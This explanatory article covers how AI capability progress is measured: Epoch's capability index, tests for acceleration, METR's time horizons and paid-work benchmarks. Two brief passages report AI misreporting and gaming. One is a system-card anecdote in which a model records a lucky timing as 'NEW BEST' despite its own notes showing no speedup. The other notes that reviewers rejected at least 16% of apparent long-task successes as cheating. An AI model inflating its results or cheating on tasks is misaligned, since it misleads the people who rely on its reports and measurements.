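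The researchers also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line explained almost the same share of the variation, 86.8% compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve, though the two imply different ability scales. Going from 90% to 95% takes the same rise in ability as going from 50% to 55% on the line, but 3.7 times as much on the S-shaped curve.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is correct in principle, because stretching the upper part of the scale and adjusting every benchmark's curve to match would leave the predicted scores unchanged but turn a steady trend into an accelerating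 one. Only the assumption that all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape rules this out, though the order of the models does not depend on that assumption.

### The test on simulated accelerations

Nobody knows the true ability of real models, so they can't be used to check whether the method would detect a change in the pace of progress. The Rosetta Stone paper therefore tests the method on simulated data, where true ability is known. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. Ability rose at a constant rate until 2027 and then at twice that rate, or four or eight times in other versions, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks.

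The researchers then estimated abilities from the scores alone and fitted two straight lines to the frontier, using the data to estimate where the first line ended. They counted a change in slope as an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all the models accelerated. Noise made the biggest difference, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

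False alarms were common. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If a real doubling had a 10% chance of happening in some period and the method never missed one, an alarm would be right only about 23% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

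The simulations were also easier than reality. They produced about 4,500 scores, over three times as many as in the real data, before the researchers removed the very high and very low ones. Each simulated model had a single ability, and its benchmarks were chosen at random.

### One ability or several

A single number for a model's ability makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI found this tendency across 17 benchmarks, where the median correlation between model rankings was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

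These correlations arise partly because scores on different benchmarks rise over the same period. Suppose that developers improve mathematics and writing through separate work, and that three successive models score 20, 40 and 60 in mathematics and 30, 50 and 70 in writing. The scores correlate perfectly even though the skills are unrelated. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

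Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first component explained about half of the variation, and its main weights were all positive, so it looks like a general ability. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting over many steps, such as when operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

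The data had many gaps, and the analysis filled them with estimates based on the five most similar models. This may have made the scores look more orderly than they were.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much larger first component, but with far fewer benchmarks. His main analysis uses MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The table shows how much of the variation the first component explained.

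| Benchmarks | Period | Models | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | All | 19 | 90% |
| Five, after removing the trend over time | All | 19 | 77% |
| Five | March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Five | April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |
| Four (without GPQA Diamond) | From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

For comparison, Krakauer cites 66% from an earlier study of 591 language models and 40% to 60% for human intelligence tests. The 77% that remains after removing the trend over time is good evidence that the common ability isn't just a result of that trend.

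Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 77% and then 64% as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but the samples are too small to show this convincingly. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, which destroys any real relationship, the first component still explained 64% or more of the variation in 5% of shuffles. We can therefore conclude almost nothing from a figure of 64% based on only four models. In all seven analyses where he could apply his own tests, they confirmed the first component but never a second.

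Another possible explanation for the earlier fall, from 92% to 77%, is that average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the ceiling, real differences between models shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining variation, which lowers the correlations even if no model has become more specialised.

Krakauer also removed the first component and looked at the correlations left over. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as evidence that models trade one skill for another. But when five benchmarks contribute equally to a common component, as these nearly did, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whether or not models trade skills. The correlations of 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval are more interesting because they go against this pattern. They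 suggest that harder reasoning and routine problem-solving are partly separate skills.

The errors in Epoch AI's formula also show that models specialise to some extent. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

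A natural response is to give each model several abilities:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1 C_1 + \alpha_2 C_2 + \dots - d)}}$$

Each benchmark then has a separate slope for each ability, and *d* sets its overall difficulty. A version with four abilities and human test-takers predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability. The abilities roughly matched abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and old question-answering tests. Some of the improvement probably came from including people, since most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and GPQA's questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern.

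Estimating more abilities also requires more data. The average model in that analysis had about six scores, or one and a half per ability, and repeated calculations initially produced different sets of abilities. They produced the same set only with further assumptions, including that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. That assumption is reasonable for comparing skills but awkward for measuring progress, because it partly assumes the progress being measured.

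Epoch AI contrasts two possible explanations for a strong common component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds, so a strong common component is not enough to establish its cause. Epoch AI treats Claude's distinctive profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

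The difference matters a great deal for tasks outside the index, but hardly at all for comparing models on the kinds of task already in it. In the deep world, a rise of 10 ECI points should also bring progress on a task that no developer has worked on, while in the contingent world it may not. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data, but outsiders rarely know what the training data contain.

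### Old models and missing scores

Comparisons over several years depend on models that have scores on both old and new benchmarks, but these models often provide a poor link between the two. For example, Epoch AI has data on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (much harder problems). Only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so they were near the top of the GSM8K curve and the bottom of the OTIS Mock AIME curve.

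When a score is near 0%, a small error in it can change the ability estimate a lot. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the difference between 1% and 7% corresponds to 10 ECI points, about as much as the difference between 27% and 73%. No model in these data has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so comparing Llama 2, which has a score only on GSM8K, with GPT-5 takes at least two steps. The full index has other benchmarks that help connect the two models, but it links them in the same way.

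New benchmarks have a related problem. When a very hard test appears, nearly all its scores are close to zero, so the data do not show whether it is slightly or far beyond current models. The Rosetta Stone researchers think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks were probably too high for this reason.

Missing scores can also bias the results. The selective reporting discussed earlier can make a model look better than it is, although the index loses very little information if a developer skips an old benchmark because its model would obviously score 99%. In Krakauer's data, which come largely from developers' reports, 58% of possible scores are missing. Early models lack results on newer benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, and many recent models lack results on older ones such as HellaSwag.

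All these problems are worst for the years before 2023, which is why Epoch AI leaves those years out of the index. In a separate check, the Rosetta Stone researchers added about 100 earlier scores. The estimated yearly rise at the frontier fell from 0.55 units to 0.42, mostly outside the range they had obtained by dropping benchmarks at random. With these data, the improvement was about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many users had the impression that the earlier step was larger.

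The researchers warn that their estimates for the older models are especially unreliable. Only a few of the models date from 2019 to 2023, and Krakauer's four-benchmark data include only three models from February 2019 to February 2023. The method therefore works best from 2023 onwards, and there is almost no data for 2019 to 2021.

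## Testing whether the pace has changed

Each model's fitted ability score and date are enough to draw a trend, but not to show that the trend has changed, because a short, noisy series almost always seems to bend somewhere. Researchers therefore judge a trend by how well it predicts later scores.

### The procedure

1. Choose the series, for example only the models that set a record.
2. Fit several rival curves to the scores up to some date. At least one should be a straight line, which stands for a constant pace.
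3. Compare each curve's predictions with the scores over the following months.
4. Move the date forward and repeat.
5. Drop some of the data and see whether a different curve wins.

Five models set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between March 2023 and June 2024, raising the top score from 126.2 (GPT-4) to 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). As a small example, the table shows what a straight line and a quadratic curve fitted to those five scores predict for three later models. All the scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

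| Later model | Straight line | Quadratic curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 129.2 | 133.8 | 136.6 |
| o1, December 2024 | 129.8 | 139.2 | 142.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 133.2 | 191.7 | 162.5 |

The first two models came out within six months of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over that period, the line has a root-mean-square error of 10.5 points and the curve 3.2. But by June 2026 the line is 29 points too low and the curve 29 points too high. The curve's smaller error over six months is evidence that the pace has risen, though it provides very little evidence about which path progress will follow for the next two years.

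### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

The most careful test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It covers four measures:

- **The ECI**, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes the series back to March 2022.
- **METR's time horizon**, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The study uses its logarithm.
- **A mathematics index**, which applies item response theory to individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the MathArena collection.
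- **A WeirdML index**, built in a similar way from version 2 of the test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways. One series includes only models that set a new record. Another includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. The other two give a value for every day, either by repeating the current record until a new one arrives or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. If developers split the same improvement into more releases, a series of releases can seem to speed up even though ability is not improving any faster. The straight-line version addresses this problem.

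The researchers then fitted eight curves, where *t* is the time in years since the first score.

| Curve | Formula | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change |
| Piecewise | One line, or a line with one break | Can change once |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises slowly |
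| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup>, with *p* above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e<sup>*ct*</sup> | Rises ever faster |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*<sub>0</sub> |

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

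For the ECI, the first round used data up to June 2024. For the other measures, the cutoff fell between January 2024 and January 2025, so that every curve had at least four or five scores to fit. Epoch AI checked the predictions for the next score and for the next three, six, nine and twelve months, and chose six months as the main test before looking at the results. To test how stable each ranking was, the researchers removed one model or a tenth of the days at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best curves. They describe this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

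On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The curve that separated reasoning models from the others did best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study leaves the growth rate unsettled.

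WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. One possible reason is that the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. Another is that the series has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The design has some weaknesses. None of the smooth curves can bend downward, so only the options with two lines could represent a slowdown. This hardly matters for the three measures that sped up, but it means the study never properly compared steady progress with a gradual slowdown for WeirdML. The fits also give every score equal weight, although GPT-4's score is much less certain than GPT-5.1's. Finally, the three accelerating measures share some data. For example, the ECI and the mathematics index both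 include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, so the three results are not fully independent.

Epoch AI itself cautions more broadly that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to check. The three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, which developers have deliberately targeted. Computers can check the answers automatically, which makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded.

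The label "reasoning" is also imprecise because it covers three changes. Within a few months, developers began using more computing power when a model answers, putting more reinforcement learning into training, and having models write out their working. The timing fits all three, so the data cannot show which mattered most.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI has published several estimates of the pace on its index.

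| Estimate | Data start | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | December 2021 | about 8 | about 15 | At April 2024 |
| April 2026 | March 2022 | – | 2 to 3 times the earlier pace | By type of model |
| September 2026 | March 2023 | 6 | 14 | By type of model |

In the first estimate, Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon had grown 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI warned that index values from before 2023 are very uncertain, and its *Epoch impact report 2025* called the result only a "potential acceleration".

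The estimates agree that the pace roughly doubled. They differ on the details for at least three reasons.

The two estimates differ partly because they treat the jump differently. The first divides the models by date, so its line for the later period includes the rise from the last non-reasoning models to the reasoning models. The September estimate fits a separate line to each type, so neither slope includes the jump. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. The September scores rise by 16 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a span that includes the jump, compared with 14 points a year for reasoning models alone.

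The index also switched to Bayesian statistics after the first estimate (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The slopes therefore belong to different versions of the scale.

The starting point probably matters most. The September estimate for non-reasoning models begins with GPT-4, whose score of 126.2 is about 3 points above the fitted line. The next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. Refitting the line to the other nine models raises the estimated pace from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. The estimate for reasoning models depends much less on any single model, since removing any one of the 13 leaves the pace between about 13.8 and 14.6 points a year.

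The claim that progress more than doubled, from 6 to 14 points a year, depends on a single model. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the earlier pace to 10.8, so the increase is only about a third. That does not make 10.8 the right figure, because an estimate should not ignore a real year with almost no new record. But a series that starts with GPT-4 counts that quiet year and omits GPT-4's big leap over earlier models. The first estimate, which goes back to 2021, includes both and gives 8. The jump of nearly 5 points in September 2024 hardly depends on whether GPT-4 is included, because the two non-reasoning lines are almost equal at that date.

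### The records of autumn 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the record next. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it a score of 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI later put GPT-6 Astra at 169. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described that score as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places both models at the top of the index.

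The September trend predicted 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2's 174 is about 6 points above that prediction, at the upper edge of the range. At 14 points a year, the trend would have reached 174 in April 2027, so the model came about five months early.

This may be the start of a faster trend, but the evidence is still weak. Even if the pace hasn't changed, about one new record in twenty should exceed the upper limit. Reasoning models set 13 records in 21 months, so this should happen by chance about once every two and a half to three years. GPT-6 Astra also has two published values, 166 and 169, and the three-point gap between them is half of Fable 5.2's lead over the line, so some of that lead could come from recalculating the index. Repeating the April study with another six months of models would provide much stronger evidence than either record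 alone.

### The claims of a stall

In late 2024 many people thought that progress was slowing or had stopped. On 19 December, Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, summarised an essay on the question by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl. The essay's argument concerned scaling, which means making models better by adding parameters, data and training time. No developer had produced a convincing leap since GPT-4, which suggested that scaling no longer worked as well as it had. The new hope was to use more computing power when a model answers, as o1 did, but it was unclear how much this would improve models.

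The index supports the observation about GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held the top place for about a year, and no model since has held it for much more than three months. The straight line through the five records up to June 2024, which failed badly in the example above, rises by only 2.3 points a year, so anyone who saw a stall at the frontier that summer was reading the recent scores correctly.

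The forecast was wrong. Epoch AI dates the full version of o1 to 17 December 2024, two days before Willison's post. o1 scored 142.7, which is 16.5 points above GPT-4. GPT-4 had beaten LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in February 2023, by the same margin. By June 2026 the record had risen another 20 points. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader from February 2024 onwards, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The individual steps are smaller than GPT-4's was, which may be one reason progress can feel slow to people waiting for another GPT-4.

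Non-reasoning models continued to improve, rising 11 points in a year from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. Reasoning models did overtake them, so the narrower claim that the older method had stopped producing gains is better supported than the broader one, but it is not fully correct.

The doubts Willison passed on about o1's method were also more specific than "AI has hit a wall". According to the essay, extra computing power at answering time should help with problems that have clearly correct answers, such as programming and mathematics, but there was little reason to expect it to help with writing or translation. Epoch AI found its acceleration in mathematics and programming, which fits the first part of that prediction. The April study didn't measure writing or translation, so it doesn't test the second part. WeirdML, a programming test with automatic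 scoring, fits the prediction poorly because it showed no speedup.

### How the choice of scale shapes the trend

Every result so far assumes that an ECI point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which the scores alone cannot establish. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it into expected benchmark scores to give it meaning. This conversion can change the shape of the trend.

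Suppose ability rises by exactly 10 ECI points every year. The table converts ability into the expected score on a benchmark with WeirdML's difficulty and slope, then divides that score by the share still missing. The log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Expected score | 23% | 39% | 59% | 76% | 88% |
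| Score divided by the missing share | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.44 | 3.22 | 7.16 |

Progress is steady in the first row. In the second it slows after year 2, with gains of 17, 20, 17 and 11 points. In the third it speeds up throughout, with each gain more than twice the one before. The same models appear in the same order in all three rows, because each row is an increasing function of the others.

Whether METR's time horizon is accelerating depends on the scale used. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight in successive years, it accelerates when measured in hours but grows steadily on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI used logarithms because they make the series roughly linear. "Acceleration" in its analysis therefore means that the horizon in hours is growing faster than exponentially, which is a much stronger claim than acceleration in hours.

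Some conclusions hold on any such scale:

- **The order of the models.** A rescaling cannot put GPT-4 above o1. It also can't change which model leads on which measure. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, by contrast with the software engineering index, where Lee reports 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. No stretching of either index alone would reverse this.
- **Dates and delays.** If one developer reaches a given score eight months after another, it is eight months on every scale.
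- **Sudden jumps.** Stretching the scale can make the jump in September 2024 look bigger or smaller, but as long as the stretching is continuous, a jump remains.
- **Sharp changes in relative speed.** Suppose that mathematics and WeirdML scores rise in step, and that on a certain date mathematics abruptly starts to rise twice as fast while WeirdML carries on as before. A smooth rescaling multiplies the pace just before and just after that date by the same factor, so mathematics still doubles its speed relative to WeirdML.

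The last point holds only if the change was abrupt. If mathematics pulls ahead gradually over three years, one can choose a scale for each measure on which both rise steadily. With a couple of dozen records it is hard to tell a sharp break from a gradual bend, and in the April study several smooth curves did almost as well as the two separate lines. The evidence that mathematics sped up relative to WeirdML is therefore suggestive at best, especially because WeirdML has so little data from before the break.

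A scale on which past progress follows a straight line is still sensible for short-term forecasts, and a departure from that line is surprising and worth explaining. But whether progress is linear depends on the scale as well as the models.

### Records as the best of many noisy scores

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and risks, describes a record inflated by luck. A user had asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST". The program had not become any faster, and the model's own notes gave its stable median as about 7.58 microseconds, 1.4% above the recorded best.

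Chance errors can raise the record on an index in the same way. Suppose that developers release ten equally good models every year and that chance errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2 ECI points, which is roughly the uncertainty for Claude Fable 5. After the first year, the record will be about 3.1 points too high on average. Over the next three years it will rise by another 0.66, 0.35 and 0.24 points, even though the models are no better. These false gains are small compared with 14 points a year, and they shrink, so luck alone can't produce a lasting acceleration. Luck matters more at the end of a series, because the last point strongly affects the slope of a line and the newest record is the most likely to be a lucky one, since no later model has had time to overtake it.

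Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, examined whether such luck alone could produce the records. If every attempt is a random draw from the same distribution, a record in the top 10% takes ten attempts on average to beat. The new record will then be somewhere around the top 5%, and the next one will take about 20 attempts. Because some records land much further out, the waiting time in the long run grows by a factor of about 2.7 with every record. In machine learning, the wait between records instead stays about the same or grows slowly. Random draws could still produce this pattern if the number of attempts grew exponentially, but Erdil and Sevilla point out that the theory could then be made to fit almost any series.

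They built a different model for the size of the improvements. The idea came from speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game in the shortest time, because it offers far longer series than any benchmark. The version for benchmarks is

$$\ln\left(L_n - L_{n+1}\right) = \alpha + \beta \ln n + \varepsilon$$

Here *L*<sub>*n*</sub> is the log-odds of the error rate after the *n*th record, α is a starting level that differs between benchmarks, β sets how fast the improvements shrink, and ε is chance variation.

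The data came from Papers with Code in November 2021 and contained 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks with at least four records, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing improvements. The model's average absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change.

The estimate for β was −0.57, so the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter of the size of the first. Gains that shrink this slowly add up without limit, which Erdil and Sevilla took as a sign that the benchmarks of 2021 were generally far from their ceilings. But the series were short, averaging fewer than four fitted improvements per benchmark. Erdil and Sevilla also expected the pattern to change as scores approached a ceiling.

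The variation is more useful than the average for testing a trend. Roughly one improvement in fifty was more than seven times as large as the model predicted. With hundreds of benchmarks, jumps this large will occur every year even if the pace hasn't changed, so one big jump isn't much evidence of a new trend. The model can't show whether progress per year has changed, because it measures progress per record rather than over time.

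### Anthropic's search for a change in slope

In April 2026, Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up AI development, and specifically whether it was helping enough to double the pace of progress. To find out, it built its own version of the ECI for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two datasets, so the scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

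Anthropic fitted one straight line up to a breakpoint and another after it, using only the Anthropic models that had advanced the company's frontier, each at its best settings. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so 1 means no change. Anthropic tried the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind these figures. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the line after that break is fitted to only two models, released two months apart, so its slope is the difference in their scores divided by the time between them. If Anthropic had announced the later model two months later, the slope would have been half as steep and the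 ratio about 2.

To check the result, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, and the ratio stayed fairly stable. It also recalculated the index for each earlier release date using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. Mythos Preview's score still has a wide margin of error, as do the scores of the strongest models on the public index. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

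Anthropic's test may also produce false alarms. It resembles the test in the Rosetta Stone paper, which detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

Anthropic accepted that its trend had steepened but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. Staff who had worked on the advances attributed them to human research, though Anthropic would not publish the details. The slope up to Mythos Preview also reflects help from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear only in its successors. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model multiplied their productivity by about four. But research also requires computing power, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress had less than doubled. Several early reports that the model had made a major discovery by itself proved overstated on closer inspection. Only the argument about timing follows from the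 index, while the others rest largely on information that outsiders cannot check.

An outside measurement supports part of the jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* uses a version of the index restricted to computer security and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two or three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Mythos Preview may be unusually strong in security. Forecasting AI Futures notes that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. The author considers Mythos Preview a likely outlier, but Opus 4.7 probably belongs to a smaller class of model, so its result does not prove that the jump was a one-off.

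## Comparing the index with evidence from outside benchmark averages

An index can pass every statistical test and still measure only performance on the benchmarks in it. Developers can raise it by training models on the skills it covers, and its points have no meaning of their own. If a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises from 150 to 160, an accountant still cannot tell whether a model can prepare a client's tax return. An outside check needs different tasks, preferably measured in a unit that people already understand, such as hours of work or jobs that a client would accept.

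### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. This length refers to the person's working time, not the model's, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

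1. Collect over a hundred self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that a computer can check. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security.
2. Pay professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model.
3. Take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours. Where there are no reliable times, use an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task.
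4. Run the model six times on each task and review suspicious runs for cheating.
5. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results and find the length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

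This is the ECI's curve with the logarithm of *h* as the model's ability and the logarithm of *t* as the task's difficulty. The important difference is that a benchmark is hard on the ECI if capable models do badly on it, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. METR's scale therefore has a unit, and a doubling of the horizon means the same thing in 2020 and 2026.

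A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near the length of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The doubling time and the latest figures

METR first published the measure in March 2025 and enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the two versions. The yearly growth figures in the table are calculated from the doubling times.

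| Version | Doubling time, whole period | Growth a year | Doubling time since 2023 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 195.8 days | 3.6 times | 165.3 days | 4.6 times |
| 1.1 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |

When METR changed the tasks, the long-run figure, which starts in 2019, hardly moved, but the recent pace rose by half. The original estimate's range of 129 to 211 days was wide enough to allow for this. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page that follows the measure, gives a doubling time of 129 days for the current fit. Its 95% interval of 104 to 158 days is equivalent to a fivefold to elevenfold increase per year.

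The estimated pace also depends on the starting date, as it did for the ECI. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gets tenfold growth a year by starting in 2024. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and can no longer be scaled up so quickly.

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR first reported about 14.5 hours but lowered the figure after finding a mistake in its curve fitting. Even the lower figure was ahead of the old trend. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

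The time horizon has largely stopped working as a measure for newer models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Too few of the tasks are hard enough for the best models, which is the saturation problem again. In October, Metavert found no horizons for the newer frontier models in METR's list. The time horizon therefore supports the faster progress shown in the ECI up to early 2026, but it can't confirm the records set that autumn.

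### Objections to the time horizon

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. Margondai and colleagues, whose review of AI progress supplied some of the earlier GPQA figures, cite Toby Ord's finding that METR's data fit a model in which every minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. They put the 80% horizon under this model at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, though the formula gives closer to a third. For a language model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that means three to four hours at 80% reliability. At 99%, the same formula gives about ten minutes.

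METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It also points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. If that is right, the objection affects how much work people should give a model, but not the estimated pace of progress.

The human times are also uncertain. METR's professionals don't know the project behind each task, so they probably take longer than someone who works on it every day. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of a new employee's or freelancer's time. An error like this doesn't affect the growth rate if it changes the times for short and long tasks by the same proportion. Guesswork about the longest tasks is more serious, because the newest models' horizons depend on them. This is why the forecaster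 quoted above did not take the 12 hours literally.

Cheating has a similar effect. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR searches for runs that involve cheating and has people check those it flags, but any it misses will lengthen the horizons of the strongest models most.

The largest gap is in work outside software. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than using automatic checks. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic check.

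These limits make the time horizon less useful as an outside check. The abilities estimated in the Rosetta Stone paper follow it closely, but developers have trained models heavily on programming, which affects both measures. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about models' abilities in design, law or management.

### Tests of paid and realistic work

Some newer tests use tasks based on paid work. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and professionals also compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At release, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons, about three times the rate of the previous generation. By December, OpenAI had reported a rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to *How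 GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025).

OpenAI also put the model's cost at less than 1% of a professional's. Margondai and colleagues object that such figures include only the cost of running the model, not the time people spend explaining the task and checking the result. The judgements are also noisy. GDPval's human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

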